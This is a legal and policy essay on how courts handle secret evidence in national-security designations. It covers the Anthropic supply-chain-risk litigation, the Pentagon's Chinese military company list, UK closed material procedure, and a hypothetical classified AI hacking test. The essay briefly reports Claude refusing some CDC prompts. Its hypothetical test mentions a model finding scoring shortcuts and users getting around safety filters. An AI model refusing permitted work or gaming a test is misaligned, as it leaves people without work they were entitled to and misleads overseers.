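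Lin had discussed what seem to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix this. The disagreement over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

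Lin's account of the facts is more convincing about sabotage, the danger that Michael's memo emphasized. Katsas reasonably raised a different danger, that a commander might not know whether a tool will refuse an order, but the Pentagon could deal with an unsuitable tool by buying another one. Both statutes allow an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" aren't reasonably available, and Lin found no sign in the record before her that officials had considered any.

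#### What counts as a supply chain risk

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts by a hostile party, such as hacking. She reasoned that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms doesn't become an "adversary", even if officials find it arrogant or stubborn. If it did, the Pentagon could apply that label to almost any supplier it disliked.

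Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The trade group CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes how the appeals judges read this language in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean only skillfully arranging or controlling something, which requires neither a bad motive nor secrecy. It therefore asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

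Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. Using the same methods of interpretation and the law's history, she concluded that Congress was worried about hostile people who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a definite risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her objection is serious because "sabotage" and "maliciously" appear in the same list as "manipulate" and both imply bad intent. The majority's reading would also cover most AI companies, since nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests.

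#### Notice, speech and deference

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Lin held that because the government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, due process required advance notice unless there was an emergency. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's August ruling for Hesai, a Chinese company on a Pentagon list. The government had shown no emergency, and Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about deployed models if officials had asked.

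The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon had promptly notified Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. Section 4713 lets officials delay notice when national security urgently requires it. Anthropic (2026) said in its opening brief that it received the notice on March 4 and the formal determination on March 19. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon considered the company's objections and reaffirmed the exclusion on June 3. By then Anthropic had been excluded for three months, which is a long wait if a factual error needs correcting.

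On free speech, Lin ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She cited Michael's complaint that the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

These differences came from a disagreement about deference, the weight judges give to the government's view of national security. Lin accepted that she owed the government some deference, but she still checked its explanation against the dates of the documents, the required procedures and what officials were doing at the time. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael,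 whose job was research and engineering, wrote it himself.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon from the beginning. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". That is true of every large AI model, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded this supplier and kept others.

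#### Neither case seems to have involved secret evidence

According to the Northern District of California ruling, the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket. It never claimed that sensitive information had prevented it from warning Anthropic. For the other case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a public four-volume appendix and, through late August, no filing marked sealed or classified. The published evidence was mostly emails, contract drafts and press articles, although the label sounded as if it rested on a discovery by intelligence agencies.

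In the California case, Anthropic could answer the government's evidence because it saw it. If Michael's memo had been classified, Anthropic couldn't have answered his claim about deployed models, and Lin might have believed it. Nobody would have noticed that the government later dropped the claim. Lin could still have compared the date of the memo with Hegseth's post and seen that the wrong official had written the assessment, because a judge can check such things without the company's help.

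Neither ruling shows how a court would weigh a real intelligence report, since neither court seems to have had one. A secret file might have contained better evidence than Michael's memo, or equally weak evidence that nobody could challenge. The D.C. Circuit ruling shows that judges may defer heavily even when they and the company can read all the evidence. Giving a judge access to a classified file therefore doesn't guarantee that she'll test the evidence in it.

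On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would agree. He noted that the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed an injunction that Lin issued in March, but the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit decides. Until a court rules otherwise, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still exclude it under the other statute.

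### Huawei equipment in Estonia

European judges have faced some of the same questions about Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. Estonia requires telecoms companies to get permission for the hardware and software in their networks. Elisa Eesti, a mobile operator, went to court after regulators restricted its use of Huawei equipment on security grounds. In 2024 an administrative court in Tallinn referred the case, *Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24), to the EU Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national judges.

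The first issue is whether EU law applies. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The Court of Justice held this in *Privacy International* (2020), a case about bulk surveillance. It thereby rejected the broad form of the argument that European rules on telecoms and trade have no bearing on a government's national security decisions.

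If EU law applies, a restriction must also be proportionate, meaning it must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. An Estonian judge might then have to ask whether Huawei antennas at the edge of a network are as dangerous as Huawei software at its center, or whether a longer deadline for replacing them would do. American judges reviewing an agency's decision for arbitrariness don't normally ask whether a milder rule would have been enough, unless a statute requires it, as the two supply chain laws do. *Elisa Eesti* also concerns whether the state owes an operator compensation for equipment it can no longer use.

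Proportionality is hard to judge without evidence about the threat. The Court of Justice faced that problem in *Kadi* (2013), after the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had linked to terrorism. It held that judges must check whether the facts support at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and that a reason that merely sounds plausible isn't enough. Kadi won because the EU had produced no evidence for its allegations against him. Under the test in *Trump v. Hawaii*, a plausible reason might have been enough for the EU to win.

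## What the affected party must be told

A judge who reads a secret file can look for contradictions in it, but she seldom knows much about the affected company's customers, contracts or products. The company knows about them, but it can correct the file's mistakes only if someone tells it what the file contains. Courts in the United States and Europe have therefore had to decide how much the government must tell it.

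### What a party needs in order to answer

A gist is an unclassified summary of classified material, written so that the affected party can respond to it. It can leave out who supplied the information and how, but it must describe what the party allegedly did in enough detail for the party to recognize the event.

Suppose an agency accuses a sensor maker of "supporting a foreign military". The company can only deny it. If the agency says the charge concerns sensors sold to a particular university laboratory in 2023, the company can produce the contract, show that the laboratory studies crop diseases, or point out that another firm with a similar name made the sale. The company also needs to know the legal test, because the sale might be real and still not count as "support". It doesn't need to know whether the agency learned about the sale from a spy or an intercepted email.

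Timing matters too. A company that receives an excellent gist a month after a ban may already have lost its customers.

### Unclassified evidence in American courts

American judges apply the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, and mostly ask whether the government showed the party the unclassified part of its file. The main precedent is *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had designated two Iranian opposition groups as a single foreign terrorist organization without warning them. The D.C. Circuit held that once the secretary of state has tentatively decided to designate a group, she must notify it, show it the unclassified material she plans to use, and let it reply at least in writing. She may keep the classified material secret, but may postpone the notice only if she shows a specific need in that case.

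The court extended this rule to business deals in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. President Obama cited national security and ordered the company to sell them, but nobody had shown it the evidence. Ralls had been able to present its case to the committee that reviews foreign investments, but it had to guess the committee's concerns. The D.C. Circuit held that the order deprived Ralls of property, so the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it. The two sides settled in 2015.

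Neither ruling helps much if everything important in the file is classified. The Ninth Circuit addressed that problem in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012). The Treasury Department had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity in 2004 and then designated it as a supporter of terrorism. For years it revealed only one of its three reasons, and the charity's guesses about the rest were partly wrong. The judges held that the Treasury should have given its reasons promptly and tried to reduce the unfairness of using classified evidence, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence.

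The charity still lost on this point because the judges, who had read the classified file, concluded that better notice wouldn't have changed the result. A party will find that conclusion hard to rebut, since it can't say how it would have answered evidence it has never seen.

*Al Haramain* binds federal trial courts in the western states, including California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered. A developer there could rely on it to challenge an is-informed letter, because the export control law does not bar constitutional claims.

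### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

In August 2026, courts in Washington ruled on three companies that the Pentagon had labeled "Chinese military companies". A 2021 law, section 1260H, requires the defense secretary to identify such companies operating in the United States every year. A civilian firm can qualify through a "close formal or informal association" with the Chinese army or certain Chinese agencies.

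The secretary sends Congress a classified and an unclassified version of the list, and publishes the unclassified one. A listed company can't get Pentagon contracts. From June 2027 the ban will also cover goods and services that the Pentagon buys through its contractors, according to Ropes & Gray. Private customers often leave sooner, which is partly why the names are published.

Since December 2024 the law has also required a public justification for each company. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the list from June, justifies listing Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, only by stating that it "is indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese army. The entry for Geosun, a navigation company, is more useful because it mentions a military production license, and Geosun knows whether it has one. Any listed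 company can ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but it must explain in detail, with evidence, why it doesn't belong on the list. Tencent would have to disprove an indirect link to an army of about two million people without knowing which link the Pentagon means.

#### WuXi AppTec and the misread percentage

WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, was also told in one sentence that a Chinese state agency indirectly owned it and that it had indirect ties to the army and to the agency that oversees defense research. WuXi had met Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025 to deny such ties. Before the second meeting, and without WuXi's knowledge, the deputy secretary of defense had told Congress that the company should go on the list. On June 8, WuXi wrote to dispute all three claims, and the Pentagon posted the list a few hours later.

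WuXi sued and, for the first time, saw parts of the internal report behind the sentence. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the Pentagon believed that a state-owned aircraft maker's investment fund held 5.32 percent of WuXi, but the fund had put 5.32 percent of its own money into WuXi shares. WuXi estimated that these shares were worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of the company. A 5.32 percent stake in WuXi would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

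The other two claims relied on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies, which listed WuXi or a subsidiary only as an outside laboratory. The same table listed the University of Michigan in a larger role, as the applicant for a study at a hospital tied to one of the universities the Pentagon had cited against WuXi. Chief Judge James Boasberg remarked that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

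Boasberg blocked the designation on August 7 while the lawsuit continues. The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November but reserved the option to relist it on other grounds, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

WuXi could deny the one-sentence justification, but it couldn't find the mistake until it had the figure and its source. The government identified no classified intelligence in the case, and the misread figure came from web posts, so the Pentagon could have shown WuXi the posts at the 2025 meeting without endangering anyone. By the time of the ruling, customers had canceled projects or begun moving them to competitors. Those customers may never return, because changing drug manufacturers can require new tests and regulatory filings.

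#### DJI and the blacked-out reasons

DJI got a report explaining its January 2025 listing, but the Pentagon had blacked out much of the reasoning. DJI could read only the heading of the section titled "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". The trial judge didn't read the hidden text either, and upheld the finding based on other parts of the report and the government lawyers' arguments.

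The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of his decision on August 14. Judge Bradley Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, applied the usual rule that a court can't supply reasons on an agency's behalf. The hidden reasons might have had nothing to do with the facts the lawyers cited. The trial judge can now read the classified text and decide whether DJI or its lawyers may see any of it.

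DJI's lawyer Derek Shaffer told *Litigators of the Week* (Todd 2026) that it was "tough to be guessing at the government's rationale". He therefore argued mostly about procedure, which a lawyer can do without knowing the evidence.

DJI could dispute the facts only in the unredacted text, and it lost that dispute. The Pentagon had cited a news article reporting that China recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", which receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers replied that the company had never received help through this program. The judges found the Pentagon's inference reasonable and gave the lawyers' denial no weight. Tax records might have been more persuasive if DJI had been able to submit them before the Pentagon decided.

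DJI also lost its argument that it deserved such a chance. Damage to a company's reputation doesn't trigger due process rights by itself. The government must also take away a legal right or largely shut the company out of its business. DJI argued only that it had been largely shut out, which it couldn't prove because it was the world's leading drone maker. It didn't argue that the list barred it from government contracts.

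#### Hesai and the right to reply first

Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, did make the argument about contracts, and it won four days later. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon must follow the 2001 rule. Before listing a company, the Pentagon must notify it of the planned listing, share the unclassified material, and allow a meaningful reply.

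The government argued that a company with advance warning could hide its ties to China by selling subsidiaries or disguising its owners. Garcia answered that the government hadn't shown how this would happen at Hesai, which is publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was interested in it. The government also argued that Hesai hadn't named any evidence that would have changed the outcome. Unlike the judges in *Al Haramain*, Garcia refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference, because Hesai couldn't tailor its arguments to evidence it hadn't seen.

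Although Hesai won, the court left it on the list while the Pentagon repeats the process properly. The rule covers only unclassified material, so DJI would not have seen the blacked-out section under it. If officials classify every important page, the company might receive little more than a warning.

Even this much would be an improvement for the AI developers that officials have restricted. When the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter in June, it could have argued that waiting for a reply would leave a dangerous model on sale. That might have justified acting before Anthropic replied, but it wouldn't explain why the letter contained no account of the danger, since the department could have written a paragraph of explanation in less time than a hearing would take.

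### The essence of the case in Europe

European courts have gone further and required the government, in some cases, to reveal part of the secret material itself. The European Court of Human Rights explained why in *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreigners whom Britain had detained as suspected terrorists. Some of the detainees knew enough to defend themselves, because the government had accused them of specific purchases or of meetings with dates and places. It had accused others of raising money for terrorists and shown them evidence of the money, but not of its link to terrorism, which was the part they needed to contest.

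The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this ruling a few months later in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. AF (No 3)*. AF was under a control order, which restricted his movements and contacts without a criminal conviction. The judges held that he must be told enough about the allegations to give useful instructions to the special advocate, the cleared lawyer who argued for him in closed hearings. The government could withhold its sources and details. But if it told him only general assertions and the case against him depended decisively on secret material, the hearing was unfair, however strong that material looked.

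This rule can force the government to choose between disclosing secret evidence and dropping its case. The home secretary revoked AF's control order rather than disclose more. The public can't tell whether the evidence was weak or a dangerous man went free to protect a good source.

How much disclosure a British court requires depends on what is at stake. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that an immigration officer suing for discrimination after losing his security clearance had no absolute right to a gist of the secret evidence. But in 2015 the Court of Appeal applied the *AF* minimum to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of the British financial system over its alleged links to nuclear proliferation. Bank Mellat's case is the closest of these to a ban on a company's AI model.

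In *ZZ* (2013), the EU Court of Justice considered Britain's refusal to readmit a dual French and Algerian citizen who had lived in the country for years with his family. The court held that the authorities may sometimes keep evidence secret, but must always tell the person "the essence of the grounds" for excluding him.

*Kadi II*, decided six weeks later, shows roughly how detailed the grounds must be. The court found the allegation that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists too vague, because it didn't identify the firms or the extremists or give any dates. Other allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he did. The court added that if evidence stays secret, judges should consider how much the affected person's inability to respond reduces its weight.

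But the Strasbourg court has accepted a procedure in which a man learned almost nothing about the case against him. Václav Regner, a senior official in the Czech defense ministry, lost his security clearance in 2006 because of an intelligence report. Czech judges read the report, but nobody told him what it accused him of. In *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017), the court ruled by ten votes to seven that his hearing had been fair as a whole, mainly because the Czech judges were independent and could read all the documents. It thought a brief explanation of the accusations would have been desirable.

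Regner had lost permission to see state secrets, which is a privilege, whereas AF had lost much of his freedom. A company whose product the government bans falls between the two. Its position would be stronger under EU law, which guarantees disclosure of the essence of the grounds, than before the European Court of Human Rights, which treats disclosure as one factor among several.

### Who gets notice of a general rule?

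These cases all involved a named person or organization. A rule for a whole industry doesn't carry the same right to a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that property owners were entitled to a hearing about what each of them owed for paving a street. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), it held that owners had no such right when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. The Court reasoned that so many people can't each have a hearing and must instead persuade officials or vote for different ones.

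In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that the public notice of a proposed rule must reveal the important technical data behind it, so that people can criticize the data. An agency can't fully do this when the evidence is classified, and it may not have to give notice at all for a rule on military or foreign affairs. People affected by a general rule may therefore learn less than a company on the Pentagon's list. The agency could still publish a gist of the evidence with its proposal, even though nobody has an individual right to one.

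Governments can also target one company with a rule written in general terms. Britain restricted Bank Mellat through an order that went before Parliament like ordinary legislation. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have heard from the bank first, because the order in fact targeted it. An American developer could make a similar argument about a capability threshold that only its own model exceeds.

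Under Executive Order 14409, the choice of a secret threshold is a general decision, but a finding that a particular model exceeds it concerns one developer. If the scheme became mandatory, the developer would have a good claim to notice of that finding. It could argue, as Ralls did, that the government was interfering with its property. The argument would be stronger for a model already on sale than for one that still needs permission. While the scheme is voluntary, the finding doesn't take away any legal right, so *Hesai* doesn't obviously apply.

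Customers have the weakest claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's right to care for patients at public expense. Many patients would have to move, but the Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the decision affected them only indirectly. A business that loses access to an AI model would probably have no right to a hearing either.

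### Three summaries of one secret finding

Suppose a law forbids the release of any AI model that exceeds an agency's secret limit for hacking ability. The agency tests a model on 40 simulated water utilities, and it reaches the pump controls in 26 of them, above the limit. The agency keeps the full report secret but could give the developer any of these summaries:

1. The model poses an unacceptable cyber risk.
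2. In agency tests, the model broke into simulated water utilities without human help more often than the limit allows.
3. The agency tested the March 3 version with its safety filters off. Each attempt lasted up to eight hours and began with a stolen employee password. The model reached the pump controls in more than half of 40 simulated utilities. It is likely that the model could do the same at some real ones. Confidence in this judgment is moderate, because the simulations had no staff watching for intruders.

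| Summary | Errors the developer could correct | What an adversary could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only gross ones, such as confusing the model with another company's | The agency is worried about this model |
| 2 | A mistake about the kind of ability, if the developer's own tests on similar networks fail | The model may be useful against water utilities |
| 3 | The wrong version, unrealistic settings, or a head start that most intruders wouldn't have | Roughly how well the model works without filters, and that a stolen password is a useful start |

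Suppose the agency tested an early version of a model, and the developer has since removed much of the model's hacking ability. With the first summary, the developer can only insist that its model is safe. With the second, it can run its own tests and get a much lower score, but it won't know why the agency's score was higher. WuXi was in roughly this position before it saw the 5.32 percent figure. The third summary includes the test date, so the developer can spot the error the same day and ask for a new test.

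The developer could also object that its customers can't turn the filters off. The agency might answer that users often find ways around filters, or that a thief who copied the model could remove them. The developer might still lose, but the two sides would be arguing about the actual risk.

An adversary would learn more from the third summary, though most of it isn't very useful. Hackers already know that stolen passwords work, and the summary identifies no real utility or software flaw. The most sensitive part is probably that the unfiltered model performs well, which makes it more attractive to steal. The agency could reduce that risk by giving the third summary to the developer in confidence and publishing only the second. Leaving out the exact score and limit also makes the test harder to game.

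A summary must also describe the actual main reason for the decision. If the agency acted mainly because an informant reported a foreign plan to use the model, even the third summary would mislead the developer, who might fix every problem with the test and still not get permission to release the model.

The first summary would fail the *AF* test because it is only a general assertion. The second might satisfy *ZZ*, and the third would probably be specific enough for *Kadi II*. In Washington, D.C., if the whole report were classified, the agency could argue that even the first summary is more than *Hesai* requires. In California, under *Al Haramain*, the agency would at least have to consider writing the second or third.

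## Who may contest the secret part in a closed hearing

Even a good gist leaves out part of the secret file. In the United States, usually only the judge reads the rest. British and Canadian courts can also bring in a lawyer with a security clearance to argue for the excluded party.

### When only the judge reads the file

American agencies usually submit secret evidence ex parte and in camera, which means the government shows it to the judge in private and the other side never sees it. The Commerce Department has written this method into two sets of regulations. Its export rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action* (2020), applies whenever a decision under review was based even partly on classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified national security information* has a nearly identical provision for decisions under Executive Order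 13873, such as the Kaspersky ban.

Both provisions state that they give nobody a right to go to court. The bureau adopted the export rule without public comment because, as it explained in *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020), the rule made no substantive change. Neither provision mentions a cleared lawyer or expert. The provisions don't forbid a judge to use one, but the judge would have to find the authority elsewhere.

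In *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Judith Rogers (2004) described how this method worked for two Saudi pilots with American licenses. In August 2002 the Transportation Security Administration told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the men were a security risk, and the FAA revoked their licenses. They appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board. An administrative judge there set a deadline for questioning key witnesses and told the agencies to list the documents they were withholding.

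A week later the FAA dropped the case. The same day, the two agencies issued new rules, without public comment, that required the FAA to suspend any pilot the TSA called a threat. The TSA immediately used them against the same two men. The pilots could now ask for the TSA's evidence, but the facts were classified, so they received only the unclassified material. When they appealed again, the safety board checked only whether the TSA had told them in writing that they were threats. The pilots denied being threats but could do little else.

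Three judges of the D.C. Circuit read the intelligence reports and ruled against the pilots. Judge Rogers wrote that the file was short and the basis for the TSA's conclusion "obvious". But the judges didn't have to decide whether the reports were true, because the rules let the TSA act on mere suspicion and its deputy administrator had said it was important to err on the side of caution. They also refused to consider information the pilots sent in after the hearing, because the TSA hadn't had it when it made its decision. If a report had confused one of the pilots with someone else, the judges would have had little chance of noticing.

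### Friends of the court and cleared lawyers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance by US intelligence agencies, also used to hear almost only from the government. In 2015, after Snowden's leaks, Congress required the court to appoint an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds that inappropriate. The amicus has a clearance, reads the secret filing and can tell the judges what is wrong with it.

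The amicus doesn't represent the people under surveillance, who don't know about the case, and in 2024 Congress restricted amici to the issues the court assigns them. But the 2015 law also lets the court appoint an amicus for technical expertise, which would be useful in a dispute about an AI model.

A company would usually rather have its own lawyer read the file. For years, lawyers with clearances who represent detainees at Guantanamo Bay have been able to read much of the secret evidence in a secure office near Washington and argue about it in closed sessions, but they may not reveal it to their clients. A company's lawyer would already know its products well and could take instructions until she read the file. The main obstacle is that the executive branch, her opponent in the case, decides who gets a clearance.

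### The British closed material procedure

British judges used to deal with secret evidence mainly through public interest immunity, which excludes it from the case so that neither side can use it. Tomkins, in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, compares this method with closed hearings. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges couldn't hold a closed hearing in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013, for civil cases in the higher courts. A case usually goes as follows:

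1. A minister asks the court to declare that it may consider secret evidence. (Other parties can ask too, but rarely do.) The judge must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose sensitive material, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. The attorney general appoints a special advocate for the excluded party, which almost always chooses her.
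3. The special advocate reads the secret material. From then on she generally can't discuss the case with the party without permission, though the party's own lawyers can still write to her.
4. She argues that the government should disclose more of the material or provide a gist. If the judge agrees, the government must disclose it or give up the point it was meant to prove.
5. The judge hears the public evidence with everyone present, then the secret evidence without the party or its lawyers.
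6. The judge writes an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the party can't read.

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) covers the year to June 2025. It came out only four months after the previous year's figures.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to use the procedure | 38 | 13 |
| Declarations allowing it | 28 | 16 |
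| Declarations revoked | 0 | 0 |
| Closed judgments deciding a case | 2 | 5 |

Some declarations were on applications from earlier years. Many of the cases are damages claims arising from the conflict in Northern Ireland, and two are challenges to orders under Britain's investment security law.

### Ouseley's review and the government's reply

The 2013 Act required an independent review as soon as practicable after June 2018. The government appointed Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, to conduct it in February 2021. In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), he concluded that the procedure was doing what Parliament had intended. He thought that without it, almost all the cases would have collapsed or forced the government to settle, because the judge couldn't have seen important evidence.

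The procedure sometimes helps the government's opponents. The Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged licenses to export arms to Saudi Arabia and won in the Court of Appeal in 2019. Judges normally presume that officials have acted properly. According to Ouseley, the group could overcome that presumption only because the court had the secret documents.

Ouseley found the damages claims harder to interpret. Ministers had wanted the Act partly so that they could defend such claims in court instead of paying to end them, but none of the claims he reviewed had gone to a full trial. Many had settled, often after the judge had decided what the government must disclose but before the claimant had seen it. The special advocates argued that the Act had therefore failed. Ouseley called that an over-simplification, since the settlements are confidential and nobody knows how the cases would have ended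 otherwise. But he wanted special advocates to attend settlement talks, where a claimant must negotiate without knowing how strong her own case is.

The most serious defect Ouseley found was a lack of support for special advocates. They needed more staff and training, and a searchable database of closed judgments so that they could find secret precedents to cite. The special advocates also complained that the government had no real incentive to finish cases quickly and blamed vague shortages for its delays. The government blamed their excessive requests for disclosure, and Ouseley didn't try to settle the argument. The government had not published its evidence to the review when the special advocates responded to it, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021).

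The UK government took 18 months to answer Ouseley. The *Law Gazette* reported that 25 special advocates, 16 of them senior barristers, told the attorney general in April 2024 that they would accept no new appointments until the government dealt with the system's defects. The government published its reply to Ouseley in May, just before Parliament dissolved, and defended the procedure as a proper balance between open justice and national security.

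It has since acted on some of the recommendations. The annual reports now list individual cases. They also state that the courts have enough cleared staff, but this covers only court employees, not the people who support special advocates.

### A search of a special advocate's safe

Special advocates depend on the government for their appointments and secure computers, so excluded parties have sometimes doubted the advocates' independence. In the early 2000s some terrorism suspects refused to deal with theirs. The government set up a separate support office in 2006, but put it inside the department whose lawyers represent ministers in the same cases. In 2011 the Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that the office and those lawyers were effectively separate.

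Mr Justice Chamberlain (2026) recounted in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* how that separation failed in January 2026. The special advocate Rachel Toney was acting for a Guantanamo detainee who accuses British intelligence agencies of complicity in his torture. She still had secret papers from a similar case that had settled, although she had twice asked officials to collect them. In December she used them to win arguments about what the government had to search for and disclose. Britain's foreign intelligence service then pressed for their return. On January 20, while she was out, government staff, including a member of the opposing legal team, went through the safe in her office and took the papers.

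Chamberlain found that nobody had broken the law and that the intelligence officers had not acted for an improper purpose. No opposing lawyer had read the papers, and Toney got them back in February. But Chamberlain called it "glaringly inappropriate" for someone from the opposing team to take part. He was also troubled that intelligence lawyers had thought Toney might deserve disciplinary action, because there had never been any basis for it. An AI developer would have similar reasons to worry, since it might send its special advocate a frank account of its model's weaknesses, and that account would be kept in the same safe.

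### LetterOne's broadband company

*L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Mrs Justice Farbey, 2024) resembles an American ban on a company's product. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen, bought a dormant company for £100 in January 2021 and turned it into Upp, a broadband network in eastern England. An official had told LetterOne beforehand that she couldn't imagine ministers intervening.

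After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote a technical paper on how Upp's owners could endanger the country. It listed access to customer data, sabotage of the network and espionage. In December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne, which owned Upp, to sell all of it.

LetterOne didn't deny that its ownership created a risk, but argued that milder measures would be enough. Officials had considered a package of such measures, based partly on LetterOne's suggestions. The owners' representatives would have seen only approved information, and an independent auditor would have checked Upp twice a year. The company received a gist of the technical paper, and two special advocates represented its interests in the closed hearing.

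The procedure was too slow to save the investment. The government asked for it in April 2023 and the court agreed in June. LetterOne sold Upp in September 2023, as the order required. The court didn't decide what could stay secret until February 2024, and Farbey heard the case that July. She ruled for the government in November, almost two years after the order, and an AI model could be obsolete after a delay that long.

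LetterOne appealed over compensation and lost. In *L1T FM Holdings Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, Lord Justice Singh (2025) noted that Farbey had based her conclusions on the open evidence and had said the closed evidence supported them. The special advocates could therefore have changed the result only by finding something secret that undermined the public case.

That case was fairly strong even without any intelligence, because Moscow could pressure or deceive the owners in ways that rules about board seats wouldn't prevent. It was much like the American argument about Kaspersky. Judges have deferred heavily to the government in all three rulings so far on the investment law, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *UK court rules no right to fair value compensation*.

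### Canada's special counsel

In *Charkaoui* (2007), Canada's Supreme Court struck down a procedure in which only the judge saw secret evidence against foreigners the government wanted to deport as security threats. The court reasoned that a judge who depends on the government for her information can't make up for having no one to contest that information. Three years earlier, the judges in *Jifry* had accepted much the same arrangement, although the pilots in that case stood to lose only their licenses. Canada's Parliament added special advocates to the deportation cases in 2008.

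In 2024, as part of a law against foreign interference, Canada extended its system of court-appointed lawyers for closed hearings to ordinary disputes with federal agencies. If someone challenges a federal decision and the government relies on sensitive information, the judge can hear that information in private and appoint a special counsel to protect the absent party's interests. The special counsel can dispute both the need for secrecy and the reliability of the evidence, but after seeing the sensitive information, she needs the judge's permission to discuss the case with the party. The judge appoints a special counsel only if fairness requires it, so a company can't count on having one.

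Phone companies may need this procedure if Bill C-8 becomes law. The government introduced the bill in June 2025, and it would let the government order phone companies to remove a supplier's equipment and to keep the order secret. An earlier version, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, had its own rules for secret evidence and didn't provide for a special counsel. Under Bill C-8, companies would challenge orders through the 2024 procedure. By October 2025 the House of Commons had approved the bill in principle and sent it to a committee.

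### Contesting a classified AI benchmark

Suppose the US scheme for frontier models became mandatory, the NSA found that a model exceeded the secret threshold, and the developer sued. The dispute would probably depend on technical details. The testers might have given the model tools that customers don't get, or counted a task as solved when the model had found a shortcut that wouldn't work on a real network. A judge or an ordinary lawyer could read the whole report without noticing either problem.

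Anyone contesting the result would first need a technical expert with a security clearance. The expert would need the test, including the tasks, the scoring software and a record of what the model did. Ideally, she would also have permission to rerun the test. She would need to question the developer after seeing this material, because only then would she know what to ask.

| Procedure | Who can challenge the secret test? | What would be missing? |
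|---|---|---|
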